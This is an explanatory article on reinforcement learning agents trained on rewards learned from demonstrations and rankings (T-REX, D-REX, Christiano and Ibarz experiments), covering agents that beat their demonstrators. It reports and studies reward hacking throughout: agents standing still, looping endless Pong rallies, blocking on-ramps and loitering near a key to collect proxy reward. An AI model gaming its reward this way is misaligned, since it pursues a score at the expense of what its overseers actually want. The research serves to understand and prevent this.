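# Agents that surpassed their demonstrators and agents that exploited the learned reward

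## What does it mean to surpass a demonstrator or to exploit a learned reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A programmer usually writes the reward function by hand, giving points for winning or for speed, for example, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers can instead infer a reward function from recordings of someone doing the task, people's rankings of such recordings, or their judgements about which of two short clips is better. The agent then trains on this learned reward. In some experiments the agent became better at the task than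 the people or programs it had learned from, while in others it found useless behaviour that scored highly on the learned reward.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the screen of a game or the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, nowadays nearly always a neural network. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, or of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number just below 1. With the value of 0.99 that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The quality of a policy π is its expected return:

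J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The demonstrator is the person or program that supplies the recorded behaviour. Many experiments use a program, often a partly trained agent, because experimenters can then control the quality of the recordings.

### Why copying has a ceiling

The simplest way to use recordings is to imitate them. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, and training stops improving it once its choices match. A perfect clone therefore plays exactly as well as the demonstrator and makes the same mistakes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) write in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance, though a clone can still do slightly better than an average recording.

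Inferring a reward does not by itself let an agent surpass its demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning, the classic way to get a reward from demonstrations, typically infers a function under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. If the demonstrator dawdles, the function has to make dawdling nearly optimal, and an agent that maximises it will dawdle too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called this a critical flaw of the existing methods. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Such a reward can be higher for behaviour that improves on the best demonstration. If the ranking suggests that going further is better, an agent can go further than any demonstrator did, and in seven of eight Atari games T-REX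 agents outscored the best demonstration.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what to achieve, which the person teaches, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out. The separation helps when judging a result is easier than producing it, which they assume is true of many tasks. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. They also point out that an agent free to find such a move can also find a bug in the simulator, so the reward has to be high for the move and low for exploiting the bug.

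### From a ranking to a reward

A ranking contains no numbers, so researchers need a rule that connects it to a reward function. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Let R̂(A) and R̂(B) be the returns that the learned reward assigns to trajectories A and B. The probability that a judge prefers B is then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R̂(B)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)))

The probability is 0.5 when the returns are equal, about 0.73 when B's return is higher by 1, and about 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

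Fitting works as follows. A neural network, the reward model, takes in a state and puts out a number. The program adds up these numbers along each of two clips, inserts the sums into the formula and reads off the predicted probability of the choice that the judge actually made. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ log P(preferred clip beats the other clip)

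Gradient descent then adjusts the network until preferred clips tend to get the higher sums. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the trained network as its source of reward.

The data can be modest. In the Atari experiments with T-REX, 12 ranked demonstrations gave 66 possible pairs, and for most games Brown and colleagues cut these into 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds, and each answer took three to five seconds. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, which limited how much a single odd judgement could affect the fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead model noise by dividing the difference in returns by a constant β. The larger β is, the less the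 labels depend on which option is better.

The formula's predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. If both clips have the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both returns equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the rewards so that their average was zero. The choice is harmless when every episode lasts equally long. But when an episode can end early, for instance because a robot falls over, adding a positive constant to every step rewards the agent for staying upright, and adding a negative one rewards it for falling quickly.

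### Two measurements, two outcomes

Two numbers determine whether a trained agent did well. The predicted return is what the reward model assigns to the agent's behaviour. The true return is what the experimenters care about, such as the game score, and the agent does not observe it.

An agent surpasses its demonstrator if its true return is higher than the demonstrator's. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish beating the average demonstration from beating the best one. In the T-REX experiments on Space Invaders, the demonstrations averaged 332.9 points and the best reached 600. An agent trained with GAIL, another imitation method, scored 370.2, which beat the average but was far below the best. Its training demonstrations were also better than these, since they all came from the policy that produced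 the best one. Beating the best demonstration is the more convincing result, and even beating the average can be formally guaranteed only under strong conditions.

An agent exploits the learned reward if it raises the predicted return through behaviour that lowers the true return or leaves it low. This is usually called reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as performing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. A low true return alone does not establish exploitation, because the agent may instead have failed to maximise the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues list that failure as a separate cause of bad scores, and in that case the predicted return is low as well.

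*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a "low" true return relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task. Reward hacking occurs when the agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Without that condition, an agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as a hacker, even though its reward was never a plausible stand-in. One of the paper's cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. The handwritten proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. A base policy modelled on human drivers scored −2,280 on the true reward. An agent trained on speed alone scored −57,380 because it had the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which kept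 highway traffic moving freely while everyone behind them waited.

Where demonstrations exist, the demonstrator is a natural base policy. Agents that improved on their starting point but fell short of the demonstrator, and did nothing perverse, belong in neither category.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues tried to sort reward functions into exploitable and safe ones before any training. They called a proxy hackable if there is any pair of policies for which it ranks the truly worse one higher. By this standard almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, one cannot tell from the label whether the policy that training produces is any good. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a narrower warning sign. Maximising the proxy can go wrong when some truly bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the truly best one.

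### Distance or survival: a worked example

Suppose we have three demonstrations of a simulated walker. In demonstration A, the walker covers 1 metre in 10 steps before it falls. In B it covers 2 metres in 20 steps, and in C it covers 3 metres in 30 steps. A judge who wants the walker to get far ranks C first, B second and A third.

One reward function that fits gives 1 point per metre, and another gives 0.1 points for every step survived. The walker moved at 0.1 metres per step in all three recordings, so both functions give returns of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C. They therefore give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities (0.73 for B over A, 0.73 for C over B and 0.88 for C over A) and the same loss of 0.75. Any weighted average of the two functions fits equally well, and further training on these three recordings cannot distinguish between them.

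They start to differ as soon as an agent tries something new. For example, an episode might stop after 100 steps if the walker has not fallen by then.

| Behaviour | Steps | Return under "distance" | Return under "steps survived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstration B | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Demonstration C | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprinting, then falling | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Jogging to the end | 100 | 20 | 10 |
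| Standing still | 100 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises distance learns to run and surpasses every demonstration. If the agent instead maximises steps survived, standing still scores as high as jogging and higher than sprinting, and it is by far the easiest of the three to learn. An agent that stands still has more than three times the predicted return of the best demonstration, but a lower true return than the worst. This is also an example of the warning sign above, because the learned reward ranks the worst behaviour in the table above the best. One extra recording of a walker standing for 40 steps, ranked last, would have exposed the mistake.

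Real agents have done this under rewards that programmers wrote by hand. The simulated Humanoid, a standard test body, earns 5 points for each timestep in which it does not fall, so standing still for 1,000 timesteps earns about 5,000. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that such bonuses led to policies that stood still for 1,000 timesteps, and that the experimenters removed the bonus during training. Removing the bonus is not always right, though. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a comparison of bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker. With 5 it balanced but never stepped forward, with 0 it tended to fall forward, and 1 worked best.

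Learned rewards can contain the same bonus even if no one put it there. In adversarial imitation, which includes GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more for actions that look like the demonstrator's. A common formula for this reward is positive at every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting it without attempting the task, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains how an agent can earn more reward by looping than by finishing the task.

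### How one run can do both

An agent can surpass its demonstrator and then exploit the learned reward in the same training run. Take the walker again, with steps survived as its learned reward. Early in training it mostly learns not to fall. It still moves at 0.1 metres per step, but it now lasts 60 steps and covers 6 metres, twice the best demonstration. An experimenter who stopped training here would report a success. With more training, the walker takes shorter steps because it falls less often that way, and it lasts 80 steps but covers only 4 metres. In the end it stands still for all 100 steps. Over these three stages, the predicted return rises from 6 to 8 to 10, while the true return falls from 6 to 4 to 0.

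Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the turning point as two inequalities between one training step and the next, with Ĵ for predicted and J for true return:

Ĵ(π at t+1) > Ĵ(π at t), while J(π at t+1) < J(π at t)

At 80 steps the walker satisfies both inequalities, but its 4 metres still beat every demonstration, so an agent can be past its peak and still ahead of its demonstrator. Wahi adds that the inequalities can miss an exploit that is present from the start, or one that raises the predicted return without changing the true return.

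In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models and called the decline after the peak "overoptimisation". On Atari, Ibarz and colleagues recorded runs in which the predicted return climbed while the game score collapsed.

### Why researchers turned to games

Telling whether an agent has surpassed its demonstrator or exploited the learned reward requires knowing the true return. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no such number, but a video game has a score. Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari partly because the score let them evaluate agents objectively and generate synthetic labels, with a program instead of a human judge picking the clip that had earned more points. Simulated robots similarly allow an objective check, because the simulator measures how far the body has moved.

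The check is useful only if the learner cannot work out the score from the screen. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven of their games, and they also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives. Less obviously, the end of an episode can reveal information about the task if a game restarts whenever the player dies, so Christiano and colleagues stopped sending that signal to the agent. In the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

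"Hidden" has a limited meaning here. With synthetic labels, and in the main T-REX experiments, the rankings came from the true score, so the reward model received the order of the trajectories but not their scores. When people supply the labels, they may want something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that the human judge penalised dying, which does not reduce the game score. A low score can therefore reflect a difference between the judge's preferences and the game's scoring, as well as a fault in the agent. Some behaviour has no game score at all, such as the backflips that Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot with 900 comparisons, so they could only publish the videos for people to watch.

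## How did game-playing agents outscore the demonstrations they learned from?

T-REX learned eight Atari games from 12 recordings each, mostly of weak play, and outscored the best recording in seven games. Brown and colleagues fitted the reward model first and then froze it, so it received no new feedback while the agent trained.

### From 12 recordings to a trained agent

The demonstrator was a program. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved its policy at regular intervals. Twelve saved policies then played one full game each. The reward model received only the screens from these games, so T-REX did not require a record of the buttons the demonstrator had pressed.

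Twelve games are very little data for a neural network, so the program cut them into thousands of pairs of short clips. For each pair, it picked two recordings, cut a clip of the same length from each, and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked game as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good game has bad moments. Brown and colleagues prevented some of these errors by requiring the clip from the better game to start no earlier in its game than the clip from the worse one. Without this rule, the program might label the untouched wall at the start of a good Breakout game as better than the half-demolished wall late in a bad one. The rule also favours reward functions that rise as a game goes on.

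When Brown and colleagues used short clips for the racing game Enduro, the agent failed to score any points. They instead used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete recordings, keeping only one frame in every three to six.

Brown and colleagues masked the score, the number of lives, and other displays related to the score: the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider, the race position in Enduro, the oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. The reward model took in four successive frames and output one number, which a sigmoid scaled to between 0 and 1. A new PPO agent then played 50 million frames to maximize the total of this reward.

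| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

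Each T-REX score is the average over 30 plays of a game, from the best of three training runs. The cloned policy, which imitated the same recordings, did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, although the Q*bert score came from a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

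The significance of outscoring a demonstrator depends on how well the demonstrator played. Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with the agents of Ibarz and colleagues, which used 3,400 comparisons during training and still beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games. But the demonstrations in those experiments were on average 38 times better than the ones T-REX received, which left much less room for improvement. In Beam Rider, T-REX beat its best demonstration with a score of 3,336, while the agent of Ibarz and colleagues scored 4,100 but fell short of its best demonstration, which had reached 19,844. Of the seven games that both methods attempted, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues scored higher in four.

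### Predicted against true return

To see why T-REX succeeded in some games and not in others, Brown and colleagues plotted the return that the reward model predicted for each trajectory against its true return. They rescaled the predicted returns because a learned reward has no natural units. Each plot includes the 12 demonstrations and other trajectories that the reward model was not trained on, some of them far better than the best demonstration.

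If the points on the plot keep climbing to the right of the best demonstration, the learned reward is higher for better play even at levels that no ranking covered, so an agent that maximises it is still rewarded for improving. If those points flatten out or scatter, a higher predicted return no longer indicates a higher score.

In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predictions tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations, and the agent beat the best demonstration in all five games. The correlation was weaker in the other three games, where the agent narrowly beat the best demonstration in Pong, achieved a huge score in Q*bert and scored zero in Hero. A weak correlation was therefore little help in predicting how well the agent would perform.

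Brown and colleagues also searched for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted reward. In Breakout, the highest had many bricks missing and the lowest had the wall intact. In Space Invaders, the highest had no aliens left and all the protective barriers still standing. No demonstration had cleared the aliens, so the reward model had extended the ranking to a situation absent from its training data.

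In the later D-REX experiments, the additional trajectories came from PPO agents that had trained longer on the true score, so they show ordinary competent play. An agent trained on the learned reward may play very differently, but the plots include no examples of such play.

### Pong and Hero

The Pong agent beat its best demonstration, but Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured long games that ended in neither a clear win nor a clear loss. The scoring may explain this. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the recorded score is the difference between the two sides. The best demonstration, at −6, was a 21 to 15 loss over 36 points, while an average demonstration lost by roughly 21 to 5, over only 26 or 27 points. Better demonstrations were therefore longer, so a reward for prolonging the game fits the ranking about as well as a reward for winning does. The walker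 in the earlier example had the same problem with distance and survival. Longer games are an improvement for an agent that loses badly, but this reward does not encourage it to win.

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. The learned reward made some sense, since its lowest prediction was for a screen where a bomb killed the player's character, but the agent scored 0. Brown and colleagues put this down to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. A score of 0 could mean either that the agent exploited the learned reward or that it failed to maximise it.

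*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more specific cause. Clips from different parts of a long game often show different subtasks, such as finding a route or fighting an enemy, so asking which clip is better makes little sense. In Breakout, by contrast, any two clips show the same activity and can be compared by how well it is done.

### Human players and human judges

In the experiments so far, a program produced the demonstrations and the true score determined their ranking. Brown and colleagues also tested demonstrations from people and, separately, rankings from people.

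For the first test, they took recordings of novice human players from the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset, selecting 12 games with different scores for each of five titles. They still ranked the recordings by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in the other two titles, which are maze games with several objectives, like Hero. It scored 551 in Ms Pacman, below the average novice's 818, and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human recording scored 2,600.

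The second test used the program's recordings again, but this time crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked them. The workers watched two videos side by side, read a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common one became the label. Brown and colleagues discarded pairs that ended in a tie or a majority for "Not Sure", which left between 54 and 59 labels per game. The table below sorts the games by how often these labels agreed with the true score. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

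| Game | Labels that were correct | Best demonstration | Agent trained on crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 655 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −13 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 0.03 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but label accuracy is a poor predictor of which five. It succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% of the labels correct, scoring slightly higher than it did with the true ranking. It failed in Hero with 78% correct, but it had also failed there with a perfect ranking, so the crowdworkers' errors cannot explain the failure. Enduro is the only game where label noise looks like the obvious cause, since the score dropped from 587 with the true ranking to almost zero.

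Brown and colleagues also deliberately added noise to the true ranking of recordings from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They swapped neighbouring recordings until a chosen share of pairs was in the wrong order, and repeated the experiment nine times at each noise level. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. This limit evidently does not carry over to other tasks, since the labels for Q*bert and Beam Rider were useful despite being far noisier.

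### Rankings from added noise

T-REX still needs someone to rank the recordings. In their second paper, Brown and colleagues removed this step with a method called D-REX, which makes its own ranking by deliberately spoiling a copy of the demonstrator. For Atari it works as follows:

1. A partly trained PPO agent supplies 10 unranked demonstrations, and behavioural cloning turns them into a policy that plays about as well as the average demonstration.
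2. The program lets this clone play with added noise. With probability ε it presses a random button instead of the one the clone chose. There are five noise levels, with ε at 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the clone plays 20 games at each.
3. The program ranks the 100 resulting games by noise level, with less noise counting as better. Games from the same level count as equal.
4. T-REX learns a reward from 40,000 pairs of clips cut from these games, and a new agent trains on it for 50 million frames.

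The ranking is only right if more noise means worse play. Brown and colleagues give a simple argument for this. Suppose that the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state, and that there are many actions to choose from. The share of actions that are not the best is then approximately

1 − β(1 − ε)

If β is 0.6, for example, the share is 41% at the lowest noise level, 70% when ε is 0.5, and 100% when every action is random. The formula doesn't account for how one mistake can lead to others. In practice, the noisy clones' average scores did fall almost steadily as ε rose.

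The noisy games also help identify which events should affect the reward. An event that becomes more common as the noise increases, such as a collision, should probably get a low reward. An event that is equally common at every noise level doesn't need to affect the reward.

Brown and colleagues had to correct one case of exploitation. The first learned rewards often included a small positive amount for staying alive, and some agents collected it almost indefinitely by sitting at the start screen without playing. They fixed this by adding four 500-step recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them below everything else. The fix relies on a modest piece of human knowledge about the task, that doing nothing is rarely the right way to play.

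The next table gives the results, again from the best of three training runs. Its last column shows a control experiment in which the agent earned 1 point of reward for every step instead of a learned reward.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX agent | Agent rewarded for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
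| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of seven games without any human rankings. The improvement was also fairly reliable within the chosen runs. In all six of those games except Space Invaders, even the D-REX agent's lowest score was higher than the best demonstration's.

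Because the sigmoid makes the learned reward positive at every step, D-REX might have taught its agents only to stay alive. The control experiment tested this by training agents with a constant reward. In Enduro and Seaquest, survival clearly did not explain the results. A player can prolong an episode indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, so the agents with the constant reward scored 0 and 1, respectively. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, however, the constant reward was enough to beat the best demonstration, and the learned reward only increased that gain.

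The constant-reward results also affect how to interpret T-REX, which passed its rewards through the same sigmoid. Its demonstrations were weaker than those for D-REX, and the constant-reward scores in the table exceed the best T-REX demonstration in five of these seven games. In Beam Rider, the constant-reward score of 5,584 also exceeds T-REX's own score. That may be why crowdworkers' labels with 63% accuracy were enough for Beam Rider. A nearly random ranking still produces a positive reward at every step, and an agent can score well in that game largely by staying alive. Staying alive earns nothing in Enduro, where the agent trained on poor labels scored as badly as one given a constant reward. The strongest evidence that T-REX and D-REX learned the games' goals therefore comes from Enduro and Seaquest.

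Pong is the exception in the other direction. The clone won by 8.6 points on average, while the agent trained on a reward derived from that clone's games lost by 9.5. Even the agent trained on the constant reward did better. Crowley and colleagues describe a weakness of D-REX that could explain this result, although they did not test it on Pong. Under the timing rule, the clip ranked higher always comes from the same point in the game as the other clip or a later one. The learned reward therefore tends to be at its minimum at the opening of a game, and it cannot fall below that level afterwards. This does no harm in Breakout, where broken bricks stay broken. But in a game against an opponent, a player can end up worse off than at the start, which the learned reward cannot represent.

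### What later methods changed

Crowley and colleagues based their method, SPLASH, on these two diagnoses. It compares whole games instead of clips, keeping only one step in 40 to save computation. A term in the loss requires the end of a won game to have a higher reward than the start, and the end of a lost game a lower one. SPLASH also uses the game's score to discard pairs that noise has put in the wrong order, so it has some access to the true reward, while D-REX has none.

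Crowley and colleagues tested SPLASH on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. Its predicted returns stayed much closer to the true ones than D-REX's, including for games better than any in the training data, and its reward fell when the opponents captured a flag. But they did not train an agent on the learned reward, so whether it would produce better players is still open. The boats they sent out on the Charles River in Boston followed the cloned policy, and won one game, lost one and drew one.

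*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) used no rankings. Its demonstration for each of six Atari games ended when the player lost its first life. A neural network learned from this recording to predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. The agent's reward was the prediction error, so the reward was higher where the outcome was harder to predict. The agents outscored the demonstrator's complete game in all six games. They also scored up to five times as much as the one-life recording, but that comparison is less demanding because the games offer three to five lives.

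This kind of reward is not based on any judgement about which play is better. Yu and colleagues argue that it still captures the player's intention, because the network also learns to infer the player's action from two successive screens. In a relevant comparison, agents trained with a simpler curiosity reward, fitted to the same recordings, beat only the one-life demonstration. Still, an Atari player who keeps finding new screens is usually surviving and making progress, so the high scores may be due as much to this feature of the games as to anything the network learned about the player.

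*TROFI*, by Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts (2025), kept the T-REX reward but changed how the agent trains on it. The agent learns only from recorded play, which game studios have in large amounts, and never tries anything out in the game. The reward model first assigns a reward to every recorded step. The agent then looks for actions with a high predicted return, but is penalized for departing from the recorded ones. In a 3D game about finding a route through a city, with the recordings ranked by their true returns, the agent scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for an agent trained on the true reward and 33.8 for a clone. The margin over cloning is small, and an agent that received the same reward for every step scored 33.1, so the data were evidently good enough that the reward hardly mattered.

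Two papers from 2026 use different information about the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the ranking with a declared limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Its main aim is to find which reward functions remain possible under that limit, rather than to produce higher scores.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that someone knows how good the demonstrators are. Their method, LEOS-IL, starts with recordings of several people or programs. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced a given action in a given state. Skilled demonstrators contribute a larger share of the good actions, so the pattern of predictions divides the data into two groups. An expert then looks at five examples to identify the good group. The agent's reward rises with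 the estimated probability that an action belongs to that group.

Pan and colleagues object that T-REX and D-REX train an agent on a fixed reward, which becomes unreliable when the agent reaches states that the demonstrations never covered. Their method, LEOS-IL, therefore keeps updating its reward model on the agent's own behaviour. They tested it on four simulated robots, using two mixtures of optimal and mediocre actions for each. The agent beat the average return of the data in seven of the eight cases. With a four-legged robot and only 10% optimal actions, the data averaged 1,816 and the agent reached 5,932. The agent never matched the policy that supplied the optimal actions, which scored 6,766 on that robot. Unlike T-REX, LEOS-IL is designed to recover the best behaviour in the recordings rather than exceed it.

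Updating the reward during training also introduced a new failure. LEOS-IL treats everything the agent does as bad behaviour and repeatedly selects the highest-scoring recorded actions as examples of good behaviour. Once the agent plays nearly as well as the best demonstrator, the two sets look alike and the reward model starts to mislabel the recordings. Pan and colleagues stop the repeated selection once it stabilises. When they let it continue on the four-legged robot, with half of the recorded actions optimal, the agent's final return fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

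## How did game-playing agents exploit rewards learned from feedback?

Two years before T-REX, Christiano and colleagues also trained Atari agents on a reward model that received no new feedback, and the result in Pong was much stranger. In their usual method, the agent trains on the current learned reward while a judge compares clips of its recent play and the reward model keeps learning from the answers. To test how much the timing of the feedback mattered, they trained other agents with a reward model that received all its comparisons at the beginning. This model got 5,000 synthetic labels, nearly as many as the 5,500 in the usual method, and they ran each game three times.

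Some of the Pong agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to changes in an agent's play as it learns. The early comparisons captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the missing part was fairly clearly the value of winning points. An untrained agent moves its paddle at random and loses almost every point, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but they give it little evidence that getting the ball past the opponent is good. Under such a reward, an agent that never misses gains nothing by ending the rally.

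An endless rally leaves the score at 0, which is far better than an untrained agent's result, so the incomplete reward improved the agent's play. But agents trained with online feedback won by about 20 points.

### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues extended this method a year later by adding demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first imitates the recordings and then plays, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from this early play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model trains on these comparisons, then stays fixed while the agent plays for 100,000 steps. The judge then compares some clips from those steps, and the reward model trains again on all the comparisons so far. This cycle runs 500 times. By the end, the agent has played 50 million steps and the judge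 has made up to 6,800 comparisons, which cover less than 1% of the agent's play.

The demonstrations influence the agent throughout training because they stay permanently in the memory it learns from, and because an extra term in its loss pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives. In some runs, a program also paired clips from the agent's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without any work for the judge.

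Most runs used synthetic labels, which arrived immediately and without mistakes. For some runs, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors, whose labels arrived about every six hours and were wrong between 5% and 10% of the time.

The table gives the results with synthetic and automatic labels. The last column is for agents trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
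|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

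The agents clearly surpassed the demonstrator in Enduro and Pong. In Breakout, the agent's average score was slightly higher than the best demonstration, but Ibarz and colleagues do not count this as surpassing the demonstrator. Scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall, which the demonstrator never did.

The demonstrations contributed little to the two clear successes. Agents trained on comparisons alone also scored 19 in Pong, and their score of 1,600 in Enduro was higher than that of the agents that had demonstrations. Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that the algorithm treats the demonstrations as good and lets them override the more accurate comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation term during training, the Enduro score rose, but the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and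 Private Eye fell. Those two games require long exploration, and agents without demonstrations made no progress in them.

Because the labels came from the game's true score, a peer reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper worried that the agent might simply be learning a copy of the game's own reward. That would weaken the paper as evidence about tasks that have no score. Using the true score also makes the exploits that follow more surprising, because the labels contained no mistakes and matched exactly what the game rewarded.

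### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

A finished reward model should be easier to learn from than an unfinished one, since it can give a new agent sensible rewards from the first step. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents with online feedback in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games show the predicted return climbing while the game score collapses. The agents were evidently good at maximising the learned reward, so the low scores were not a failure to learn. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games.

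The paper links to videos of the exploits but does not describe them in words. It does explain that they were possible because the learned reward was less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and in some games an agent can take advantage of rewards that come at slightly the wrong time.

Suppose a judge compares two clips from a game. In the first, the player walks up to a key and picks it up on the last step. In the second, nothing happens. The judge prefers the first clip. One reward function that fits this preference gives 1 point for picking up the key. Another gives 0.04 points for each step spent near the key, and the first clip has 25 such steps. Both functions give that clip a total of 1 point, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability, 0.73, that the judge prefers it. But under the second function, an agent that stands beside the key for 1,000 steps earns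 40 points. Picking up the key would make it disappear and end the reward.

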